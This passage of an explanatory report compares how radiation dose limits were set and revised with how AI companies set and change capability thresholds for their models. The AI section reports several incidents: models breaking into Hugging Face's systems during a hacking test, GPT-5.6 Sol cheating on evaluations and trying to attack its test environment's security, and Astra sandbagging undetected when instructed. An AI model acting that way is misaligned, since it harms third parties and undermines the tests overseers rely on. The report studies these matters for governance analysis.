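- Employers would no longer have to follow ALARA.

The petitioners argued mainly from hormesis, the claimed benefit of small doses. The NRC rejected the petitions in August 2021. It found no compelling evidence for hormesis and noted that none of the authoritative scientific advisory bodies supported using it to set rules. It also defended ALARA, saying that an employer complied by taking reasonable measures and did not have to reduce doses to the minimum.

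### The order of May 2025

On May 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations. The order was part of a plan to raise American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. Section 5(b) told the NRC to reconsider the linear model and ALARA, and specifically to consider "determinate radiation limits." Such limits would require little more of an employer whose workers stayed below a fixed dose.

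Zhang (2026), in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*, quotes the order's claim that the two principles "lack sound scientific basis". The order's example of an irrational result was requiring plants to protect people from radiation below natural levels. The limit for the public is below the average natural dose, but it applies only to radiation that a plant adds, and under the linear model the added risk is the same whatever the natural dose. The requirement therefore seems irrational only if one already doubts the linear model.

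The Energy Department acted first. In 2025 it removed ALARA from its regulations without asking for public comment, according to Zhang. The department's regulations cover its own reactors and some that contractors run for it, including those in a new pilot program. The NRC's rules cover commercial power plants and most civilian uses of radioactive material, such as those in hospitals.

### What the NRC proposed

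The NRC announced its proposal, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, on July 1, 2026, and published it two weeks later. The proposal would delete ALARA from the NRC's regulations but keep the main dose limits and the linear model, so it did only part of what the order had suggested.

The NRC considered a system of determinate limits, which for cancer would require a threshold, and decided that the science did not support one. It cited an earlier staff paper, which argued that such a threshold could exist only if cells repaired DNA perfectly at low doses, or if a single track of radiation through a cell could do no harm. It also cited a 2020 analysis, which concluded that the threshold, if one exists, is no higher than 10 mSv, a fifth of the worker limit.

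The NRC acknowledged that cells repair and adapt in ways the linear model doesn't account for, but it found no alternative with enough scientific support to put into a regulation. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* points out that keeping the linear model may also help the NRC in court, since it had reached the same conclusion in 2021 and little new evidence had appeared since.

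In place of ALARA, employers would follow what the NRC calls a graded approach to dose management, with requirements that begin at stated doses:

- Above 1 mSv a year, employers must train workers in radiation safety.
- Above 5 mSv a year, they must monitor each worker's dose.
- As doses approach the limit of 50 mSv, they must take stricter precautions, such as more shielding or more planning of the work.

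The first two requirements already exist. Below the limit, an employer could also decline further protection by showing that it cost too much. The NRC gave $5,200 per person-rem, a unit of total dose to a group, as an example of a reasonable cost. At the ICRP's figure of 5 percent per sievert, one person-rem carries about a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing serious harm, mainly fatal cancer. The threshold is therefore not low, since it works out to about $10 million for each case avoided.

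The NRC proposed keeping the main limits but adding several exceptions. Workers could exceed certain annual limits if their employer took specified precautions and kept their doses within a multi-year limit. Plants could apply case by case for higher limits on doses to the public. People caring for patients who had received radioactive treatments could volunteer for higher doses.

The limit for the lens of the eye would remain 150 mSv a year. The NRC defended this by noting that 150 mSv is less than half of the ICRP's new cataract threshold, but that threshold applies to a worker's total dose, not the dose in a single year.

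Comments were due by August 31, according to National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026). Four days before the deadline, Brumfiel's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) still described the change as a possibility. No final rule had appeared by autumn 2026.

### The argument over ALARA

Supporters of the change mostly argue that ALARA no longer works as intended. The American Nuclear Society, a professional association quoted by Zhang, says employers often just minimize doses instead of weighing costs against benefits. The NRC now agrees, and found that many companies spend far more to avoid a person-rem than its own guidance recommends, partly because they cannot tell when an inspector will be satisfied. Justin Friedman, a nuclear energy consultant quoted in KIRO 7's *As Trump boosts nuclear power*,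 called the rule a "moving target".

This complaint is reasonable. Under a rule to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA), a company that has already reduced its workers' doses to 2 mSv a year has no obvious place to stop. The NRC said it had considered only clarifying what ALARA meant, but did not expect that to solve the problem for long.

The argument about cost is less convincing. The NRC estimated that the whole proposal would save the industry about $9.5 million a year, or about ten cents per kilowatt across 100 gigawatts of nuclear capacity. The estimate leaves out benefits that the NRC could not quantify, such as faster design of new reactors, and those may be larger. But the estimated savings are too small to suggest that ALARA has been a major obstacle to nuclear power.

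Supporters also say nobody has demonstrated harm at the doses in question. That is correct for a few millisieverts, even after INWORKS. But the NRC (2026) went further in its press release, describing its dose limits as well below the levels associated with known health effects. That is defensible for the public limit of 1 mSv, but much harder to defend for workers. INWORKS found more cancer deaths as total doses rose within the range up to 50 mGy, an amount a worker can legally receive in a single year.

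The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that opposes the proposal, says there is no technical or practical basis for changing how the NRC uses either the linear model or ALARA. Chanese Forté, one of its scientists, accused the government of following the wishes of the executive branch and of companies that stand to profit. Her colleague Edwin Lyman warned that parts of the proposal could raise the doses people receive without breaking the main limits. He cited in particular looser standards for the radioactive material that plants release.

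The American limit depends on ALARA more than the international one does. In 1991 the NRC justified 50 mSv a year by saying that a worker's risk of fatal cancer would roughly match the risk of death in other industries. At the ICRP's later estimate of 4 percent per sievert, a year at that limit carries a risk of 1 in 500, twenty times the 1 in 10,000 that the ICRP had used as its standard for a safe industry. The limit has been tolerable in practice because few workers come near it. The average person in INWORKS accumulated about a third of one year's limit over an entire career.

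Employers would still have reasons to keep doses low. Work in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive, because companies must restrict access and survey them more often. Doug True of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, told reporters that plants would not "let everything run up to the limits". The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, also expects little change at existing large reactors, which already have their shielding and routines. Designers of new reactors have yet to decide how much shielding to install, and under the proposal they could justify installing less.

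## Why each limit seemed well founded when it was set

The experts who set radiation limits studied people or animals exposed to radiation and judged how much exposure was acceptable. The table compares the evidence they had.

| Limit | Harm looked for | People observed | Length of observation | Safety margin | What later prompted a change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X-rays, 1934: 0.2 R a day (0.1 in the United States) | Skin burns, blood changes | Staff at several good hospitals, number unknown | Unknown, probably ten years or so at most | Tenfold or none, depending on the account | A larger workforce, new kinds of radiation |
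| Radium in the body, 1941: 0.1 microcurie | Jaw disease, anemia, bone cancer | 27 people with measured radium | Often 20 years or more | A twelfth of the lowest amount in an injured person | Nothing, since no committee cut it |
| 1948 to 1950: 0.3 R a week | Leukemia, blood damage | Radiologists and other X-ray workers, plus animals | About 14 years under the old limit | About half the old limit | Fear of inherited mutations, then leukemia in bomb survivors |
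| 1958: 50 mSv a year on average | Inherited mutations, leukemia | Bomb survivors and X-ray patients, plus flies and mice | About 12 years for the survivors | A third of the old limit | Higher estimates of cancer risk |
| 1977: 50 mSv a year, kept for a new reason | Fatal cancer | Bomb survivors, X-ray patients | Up to 30 years | None at the limit, though typical doses were a tenth of it | Longer follow-up, corrected doses |
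| Lens of the eye, 1980: 150 mSv a year | Cataracts | Mainly radiotherapy patients | Often too short | Half the supposed threshold, over 50 years | Cataracts at much lower doses |
| 1990: 20 mSv a year on average | Fatal cancer | Mainly bomb survivors | About 40 years | None, since the ICRP called it barely tolerable | No cut since |

### Three reasons for a cut

The main limits for workers only ever went down. At a conference transcribed in a report by the Pentagon's Defense Atomic Support Agency (DASA), the physician Frank Fremont-Smith complained, "We've had to lower the amount year by year." He thought the experts should have started with a cautious figure and raised it as they learned more.

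A committee might cut a limit for any of three reasons:

- New evidence shows that the dose does more harm than the earlier committee thought.
- More people, or different people, now receive the dose.
- The committee has become less willing to accept a risk it already knew about.

Only new evidence of harm shows that the earlier committee had its facts wrong.

The limit was cut in 1948 mainly because more people were working with radiation. H. O. Wyckoff, who had chaired one of the American committee's working groups, answered Fremont-Smith with reasons from the 1954 handbook: committees now measured the dose in the organ instead of at the surface, radiation came from more kinds of sources, and biologists knew more about its effects. Despite this new knowledge, the handbook found no direct sign that the old limit was too high. *Maximum Permissible Dose*, the Army lesson, likewise lists the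 larger number of people first among its reasons.

A dose that injures one person in 1,000 would injure three of 3,000 hospital workers, and probably nobody would notice. The same dose would injure 200 of 200,000 nuclear workers, which gives a government more reason to act, although each worker's risk is the same. If the dose was too dangerous for the larger group, it was already too dangerous for the smaller one. Inherited mutations are an exception, because their effect on later generations depends on the total dose to the population.

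The 1958 cut was also made mainly because of how many people were receiving radiation. In 1954 the National Bureau of Standards handbook still said that genetic damage to the population would not determine workers' limits "for some time to come". When the Academy made its genetic recommendations in 1956, Muller's discovery was nearly 30 years old. More recently, fallout had added to the doses that almost everyone received, and nuclear power was likely to add more. The leukemia among bomb survivors was new evidence of harm, but it played a smaller part.

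The ICRP's 1985 cut in the public limit, from 5 mSv a year to 1, is the best example of a committee becoming less willing to accept a known risk. The ICRP had kept the 5 mSv limit in 1977, and by 1985 it had not yet raised its 1977 estimate of the risk per sievert.

New evidence of harm was the main reason for only two of the cuts, the 1990 cut for workers and the 2011 cut for the lens of the eye. The 1990 limit allowed a higher estimated risk than the ICRP believed it had accepted in 1977, so the ICRP had become, if anything, more willing to accept risk. The earlier lens limit is the clearest factual error, because the estimated threshold for cataracts turned out to be 30 times too high.

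A committee can also cut a limit for one reason and later learn of a better reason for the cut, as the American committee did when estimates of cancer risk rose in the decades after 1948.

### What a healthy group can prove

Most of the early evidence came from people who seemed well. If a dose injures a fraction *p* of the people who receive it, the chance that *n* people all escape injury is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. An investigator who sees no injuries among *n* people can therefore rule out only rates above roughly 3/*n*.

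For 30 healthy operators, 3/*n* gives an upper limit of 10 percent on the rate of harm. The shortcut is inaccurate for very small groups, but the full formula still works. It gives an upper limit of 95 percent for Barclay and Cox's single case, a person who tolerated about 4.2 R a day for six years.

The rule also shows how hard it is to prove that a job is safe. The ICRP's 1977 benchmark was one death per 10,000 workers a year. To show that a hazard met it, an investigator would need 30,000 worker-years without a death from that hazard.

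The rule of three works only for injuries that nobody gets without radiation. About a fifth of Americans die of cancer anyway, so an investigator has to find extra deaths among the ordinary ones. Suppose *N* people each receive *D* sieverts, and each sievert adds a risk *r* of fatal cancer. Then:

extra deaths = *N* × *r* × *D*

chance variation in ordinary deaths ≈ 2 × √(0.2 × *N*)

The extra deaths grow in proportion to *N*, but the chance variation grows only with its square root, which is why a tenth of the dose calls for a hundred times as many people. At the ICRP's 5 percent per sievert, the numbers are:

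| Dose to each person | People in the study | Ordinary cancer deaths | Extra deaths | Chance variation, either way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 Sv | 500 | 100 | 25 | 20 |
| 0.1 Sv | 50,000 | 10,000 | 250 | 200 |
| 0.01 Sv | 5 million | 1 million | 2,500 | 2,000 |

These groups are close to the minimum size. Chance would still hide the extra deaths about three times in ten, and doubling the groups would reduce that to less than one in ten. The number of people needed also depends on the risk per sievert. Schillaci gives a hypothetical example in Los Alamos Science that assumes a risk of only 2 percent per sievert. If 1,000 people each receive 1 sievert, 220 die of cancer instead of 200, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A study would need at least 2,000 people to detect a risk that small.

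At the doses allowed in 1934, a small group might have been enough to reveal the extra cancer deaths. Thirty operators who spent ten years at the international limit would each have received about 5 sieverts. By modern estimates, about 13 or 14 of them would have died of cancer instead of six, a larger difference than chance would usually produce. But somebody would have had to follow them until they died, so the main problem in the 1930s was time. Today's doses are so much lower that the main problem is studying enough people to detect an effect.

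### Stopping too soon

A ten-year study will miss a cancer that takes twenty years to appear, however many people take part. Committees also tended to have less experience with a limit than its age suggested. The American limit was about 14 years old in 1948. If hospitals had hired at a steady rate and nobody had left, the average worker hired in that period would have spent seven years under it. Workers on the bomb project had spent at most six years under it.

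Long after researchers knew about latency, they were still drawing conclusions too early. Schillaci wrote in 1995 that studies of British and American radiologists could no longer demonstrate any hazard once protective practices came in. Six years later, the British study reported its late excess of cancer deaths among men who had registered after 1920.

Some of the evidence was that doctors had not noticed a problem. The 1954 handbook considered whether radiation had caused sterility, stillbirths or abnormal children in radiologists' families, and concluded that any such effects "have not been so marked as to attract attention". It used much the same argument about cataracts. Since these problems also occur without radiation, a moderate increase could have gone unnoticed unless someone counted the cases and compared the number with that in other families.

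### A margin against the wrong injury

Safety margins reassured the committees, but a margin against one injury may give little protection against another. The 1934 limit was hundreds of times lower than the dose that burns skin, but by modern estimates it carried a large risk of cancer for anyone who received the full amount for years.

One reason is that radiation reaches different organs in different amounts. The National Bureau of Standards described experiments in which very large doses of beta rays seriously damaged rabbits' skin without changing their blood counts, because the rays did not reach the marrow. Penetrating X-rays can damage the marrow without visibly harming the skin.

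### Agreement among experts

The agreement between Mutscheller and Sievert would have been more convincing if they had used different methods. They used much the same one, so a flaw in it could have affected both results. Some of the other apparent support was weaker still. In his report for the League of Nations, Wintz noted that Glocker and Reuss, and later Behnken, "assume the same value" as Mutscheller, so their papers did not necessarily add any new observations.

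The same problem affected the committees of the 1950s. In a 1960 report reproduced by the EPA (2015), the Federal Radiation Council described the recommendations of the NCRP, the ICRP and the Academy as "in rather close agreement", but the three bodies relied on much the same studies and shared some members. Muller, for example, served on both the NCRP's subcommittee and the Academy's genetics committee.

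These weaknesses explain much of the pattern Fremont-Smith complained about. Small groups, short studies and a focus on the wrong organ tend to make harm harder to detect, so early limits were more likely to be too high than too low. When committees began estimating the risk of low doses from the effects of high ones, they could err in either direction, and they underestimated the risk of cancer while overestimating the risk of inherited mutations.

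### Who set the limits

The people who set the limits mostly came from organizations that used radiation. According to the Institute of Medicine, the international body asked each country in 1928 to organize its own protection program, and Taylor formed the American committee in response. By 1954 that committee represented twelve organizations:

- five medical societies
- the Army, the Navy and the Air Force
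- the Atomic Energy Commission
- the Public Health Service and the National Bureau of Standards
- the electrical manufacturers' trade association

The list includes no labor union or patients' group. Until about 1960, the federal government took its radiation standards from this committee, over which it had no authority.

Radiologists had a strong personal interest in safe limits because they and their colleagues were the ones getting hurt, so it is hard to believe that they knowingly chose a dangerous figure in the 1930s. The conflict of interest was greater after the war, when officials responsible for building weapons and reactors helped decide how much radiation other people could receive. Lambert argues that experts then had to find limits that would not appear to restrict the expansion of these industries. He cites no document showing that this determined the numbers, and the committees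 halved the limit just as the industry was growing. But cost probably influenced how far they went, since the Army lesson gives affordability as one reason for choosing that reduction.

Leaving patients out of the limits was reasonable, because a patient may gain much more from an X-ray than she risks. But it meant the limits did nothing about unnecessary X-rays. Lambert cites a 1989 estimate by Richard Doll that X-rays of pregnant women had caused about 5 percent of childhood cancers, or about 75 cases a year in Britain and 300 in the United States.

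### Limits that matched existing practice

Wintz was open about wanting a limit hospitals could meet. He wrote that strict rules also restricted the good X-rays could do, so governments had to find a middle course. He defended his figure partly by reporting that no room in his clinic exceeded it.

He also calculated how much lead a hospital would need to meet his limit, assuming a tube current of 5 milliamperes and a distance of one meter. The results were very close to the international rules of 1928, which contained no dose limit at all:

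| Tube voltage | Lead required by the 1928 rules | Lead calculated from Wintz's limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 75 kilovolts | 1.0 mm | 1.1 mm |
| 125 kilovolts | 2.0 mm | 2.0 mm |
| 175 kilovolts | 3.0 mm | 3.0 mm |
| 225 kilovolts | 5.0 mm | 5.2 mm |

The match is closer than it may look, because at 200 kilovolts an extra millimeter of lead cuts the dose to a fifth. It depends partly on the current and distance that Wintz chose. Still, if Mutscheller's limit was simply the dose at well-shielded hospitals, as Wintz believed, one would expect it to require about as much lead as good hospitals already had.

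A limit based on what good employers can achieve can fall as equipment improves, even if nobody learns anything new about harm. It also becomes easier to cut once most employers are well below it. A survey covering about 30,000 American workers found an average dose of roughly 3 mSv a year in 1960 and 1961, when the limit averaged 50 mSv a year. Such a limit is still useful because it forces the worst employers to catch up with the better ones, but good employers' ability to meet it is not evidence that it is safe.

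### What the committees admitted

In their defense, the committees often said how little they knew. Wyckoff pointed out that the American limit of 1936 was provisional and the committee had advised adding a "generous safety factor". The scientists who met in Canada in 1949 said that the risk to an individual, however small, "is believed not to be zero", in a passage Lambert quotes. The National Bureau of Standards warned in 1954 that its recommendations "cannot be regarded as permanent" and urged employers to keep doses as low as practicable. Taylor wrote in *Physics Today* that experts assumed, "with great prudence, but without proof", that unnecessary radiation was harmful.

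J. Samuel Walker, a former historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, writes in *Permissible Dose* (2000) that the early committees knew their figures were not definitive, but were confident that the limits gave enough protection to the small number of people who then worked with radiation.

The committees' warnings about uncertainty are good evidence that they did not claim certainty, but weaker evidence that they were not overconfident. An employer could check a dose against 0.3 R a week, but could not work out from a general warning about uncertainty what to do differently. The 1954 handbook also called appreciable injury during a worker's lifetime "extremely unlikely" at its permissible level. Someone who received the full 150 mSv every year for 40 years would have accumulated 6 sieverts. At the ICRP's 1990 estimate of 4 percent per sievert, their chance of a fatal cancer would be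 roughly 24 percent. Few workers received anything like that much, but the handbook's assurance applied to those who did.

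## 2023 to 2026: how thresholds for AI capabilities are set and changed

AI companies began writing thresholds for their own models in 2023. Anthropic published its first set that September, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. These thresholds were meant to prevent harms that had not happened, such as an engineered epidemic, so the companies, unlike the radium committee, had no injured people to examine.

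### Anthropic's first weapons threshold

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, has four thresholds. One, CB-1, concerns known types of chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage, and to use it.

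Anthropic started from threat models, which are accounts of how a model might lead to mass harm. The definition contains no number, so somebody still has to decide how much help is "significant". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. The chief executive and the officer also make the final decision on whether an assessment of the models' risks is adequate.

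Anthropic first applied the matching safeguards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the tests included trials of whether the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon, attempts by experts to extract dangerous advice, virology problems, and tasks about evading the checks on orders for synthetic DNA. The results did not show that the model was over the threshold, but Anthropic could not rule it out and applied the safeguards.

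Those safeguards, called ASL-3, include software that screens requests and answers for dangerous content, exemptions from the screening for trusted users, and payments to outsiders who find ways around it. Anthropic also has to guard against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could run the model without any screening.

### OpenAI's Critical level and Google DeepMind's levels

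OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical needs them during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can do either of these things:

- find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks on them, without human intervention
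- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company first published the framework well before its models approached such abilities. The threshold was therefore a forecast of what would be dangerous. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. Accounts differ on who now does the assessments. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) covers both a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026 and OpenAI's reply that the team still exists.

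Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its capability thresholds "critical capability levels". In the September 2025 version, a model reaches the first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if, in scenarios the company has set out, it helps people with low to medium resources enough to increase expected harm on a severe scale. The company runs early-warning tests for this. Google DeepMind (2025) says it follows these tests with a broader analysis of the model and an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. A model that reaches a level needs stronger protection against theft and misuse, though the company says it applies some safeguards earlier.

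The independent review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the tougher security standard in the framework's April 2026 version but calls the new governance section thin. It objects that the framework still depends on the company's own judgment, with little outside accountability.

### Thresholds in law

Legislators have mostly used a quantity that is easier to check: the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. A common rule of thumb is

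operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

where a token is a word or piece of a word in the training text. A model with 500 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10^25 operations.

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as posing a "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer must test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California adopted the same figure in its frontier AI law, SB 53. The model in the example would fall under the European rules but not the Californian ones.

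Neither figure is based on evidence that models become dangerous at that level of computation. Both were near or above the amount used to train the largest models of 2023. Outside estimates suggest that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model that year, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the European threshold covered the largest known model, while the American one would apply only to later, larger models. The European law uses computation as an approximate measure of ability and lets the European Commission change the threshold.

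The approximation gets worse as training methods improve. Anthropic's policy includes an example in which developers become three times as efficient over a baseline period. If that period is a year, a model that took 10^25 operations to train would take about a third as many a year later, and a ninth the year after. A fixed compute threshold would then miss models as capable as those it was meant to cover.

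California, New York and the European Union now require leading developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its European and Californian duties, and it has risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists the tracked categories in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but not manipulation or loss of control.

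### Astra and the Critical threshold

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical cyber level. It had come to this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use in which the model could act through software tools.

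OpenAI was already dealing with a related failure from July, when other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave both events as reasons for slowing down. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. It estimated that the new monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing required by whatever it monitored.

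On September 1 OpenAI said that Astra did meet the threshold, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence:

1. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that it might have seen some of the answers in training.
2. OpenAI therefore assembled 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and along the way it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.
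3. Experts then set it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built an attack that took control of commands on a computer when the browser opened a file, and another that turned an ordinary user account into one with full control.

This is strong evidence that Astra could find and exploit new flaws in well-defended software. It is less clear that the evidence covers "many" critical systems and "all severity levels", since OpenAI did not say how many systems count as "many" and described only a few targets. OpenAI's experts used their judgment to make the designation, and they chose the more cautious option.

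Two days later OpenAI released the model. Under the framework, a Critical model can go on sale if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI decided that Astra's safeguards did. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organizations got the model first and that paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers would get it within days. Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI admitted that the restrictions would sometimes block legitimate work, including by people defending their own systems.

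In published safeguard tests with prompts designed to get around its training, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The screening software and monitoring have to stop the rest, about one in 12. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also discloses that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told it to underperform on purpose, it could do so without detection. That is a problem for any threshold that depends on test scores, although Astra was following instructions in these tests, and OpenAI reports that it otherwise breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol.

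The Michael Dukakis Institute wants a public registry of models that cross such thresholds. It credits OpenAI with unusually good disclosure, including of facts against the company's own interest, but objects that OpenAI defined the "Critical" threshold, created the scale and assessed the model itself. Outsiders cannot tell whether another company would have rated the same model the same way.

In November OpenAI gave a second model, GPT-6 Cyber, the same rating and released it to a small group of vetted customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI said its researchers had used the model to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser and to help build working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown.

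### Over one weapons threshold but not the next

In July 2026, Anthropic decided to treat Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It came to the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

A model reaches the CB-2 threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to design, test, produce and spread a new weapon without recruiting one of the few hundred world-leading specialists they would otherwise need. The weapon must be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A model that reaches the threshold would need protections at least as strong as ASL-3 across a wider range of uses. Anthropic recommends stronger protections for the industry as a whole, so that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights or reliably get around the safeguards.

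The wording dates from May 26, 2026. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, published by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, says the earlier version was about help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" and that Anthropic called the change a clarification. In June, Anthropic judged that another model, Mythos 5, had not reached CB-2, though it found the question much less clear than before. Anthropic thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

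That finding of significant help to a capable team sounds like what the earlier threshold described, while the new one requires the model to substitute for a specialist. Anthropic may be right that the new text better describes the danger it had in mind. But it made the threshold harder to reach shortly before a model came close to it, and outsiders cannot check which reason mattered more.

### Why test results leave so much open

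Anthropic had expected its thresholds to be clearer. When it rewrote its policy in February 2026, it described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology (Anthropic, 2026). Its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing a virology test does not show that a model would help an amateur in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a large trial of lab work to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

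Weak testing can also make a model look less capable than it is. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

Cheating causes a different problem, most clearly with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR, a research group that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026 its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ran from 11 hours (about a day and a half of work) to over 270 (nearly seven 40-hour weeks), depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated.

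Neither way of scoring cheating is obviously right, because counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do, and counting it as failure underrates a model that could have done the work honestly. Getting around a test can also take dangerous skills. OpenAI later gave GPT-5.6 Sol very hard hacking tasks in a simulated test environment, with a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without production safeguards, the model tried to attack those systems in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did.

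The range matters when a threshold is a number. Anthropic's first policy used tasks that take an expert two to eight hours as a benchmark for autonomy, and GPT-5.6 Sol exceeds that however its test runs are scored. If the threshold were 40 hours, the same runs would put the model well below or far above it, depending on the scoring.

### Which way the rules have moved

The frameworks have changed often, and not in one direction.

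| Date | Company | Change | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Added a threshold for AI research, but the ability to replicate autonomously no longer triggered stronger safeguards by itself | Mixed |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Added a threshold for help to state weapons programs, but dropped a promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Allowed itself to adjust safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar ones | Looser |
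| May 2025 | Anthropic | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security must stop | Looser |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped its pledge to stop without adequate safeguards, and began regular risk reports | Looser on stopping, stricter on disclosure |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Added "tracked capability levels" and a tougher security standard | Stricter |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Let its trust demand outside review of risk reports | Stricter |
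| May 2026 | Anthropic | Reworded the threshold for new weapons | Probably looser |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Narrowed the threshold for automated AI research | Looser |

Anthropic made the change in May 2025, the same month it first put ASL-3 into effect. Its reason for the change was that very few employees could steal a model, and that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards.

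In July 2026, Anthropic changed its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. One way to cross the threshold is for automation to double the rate of overall progress. If models normally became nine times better in a year, by Anthropic's combined measure of computation and efficiency, doubling the rate would make them about 81 times better, or two years' progress in one. Anthropic now specifies that a model does not cross the threshold if AI is doing much of the work but progress stays steady because something else has slowed down. It argues that a steady trend gives no strong reason to expect acceleration, and concedes that the threshold has been hard to put into practice.

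The biggest change was version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in February 2026. Until then, Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy a model unless it had adequate safeguards. It now promises to delay in only two situations, both involving a model that crosses the automated-research threshold:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
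- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks. Anthropic must then match their precautions before going on.

It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it does not promise to.

Anthropic's main argument was that one company cannot make the world safe by stopping. If careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development, and the careful ones lose the chance to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the higher standards by itself, citing a finding by the research organization RAND that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. Anthropic could have kept the pledge by defining the higher safeguards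 to be easy to meet, but it said this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

The argument depends on what rivals would do, and Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears has not yet arisen. Every leading company can reason the same way, and if they all do, none of them will stop. OpenAI's clause of April 2025 has a similar weakness. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) connects the clause to growing commercial pressure to release models quickly. But OpenAI did slow down for two weeks in August 2026 without any agreement from its competitors. This suggests that a company can manage at least a short pause, though it is little evidence about a pause that might last a year.

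In place of the pledge, Anthropic now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead mainly by the risks that other companies' models already pose, its board and trust must both approve the report. But outside review is automatic only when a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version of the report omits important information. Otherwise the trust has to ask for it.

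OpenAI said in August that it would also revise its framework. By November 18 it had announced new procedures but no new version. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review at each stage from training to release, and says that the company now believes it should train its most advanced models without live access to the internet. OpenAI was holding back Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards.

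## What the radiation record implies for AI thresholds, and where the comparison fails

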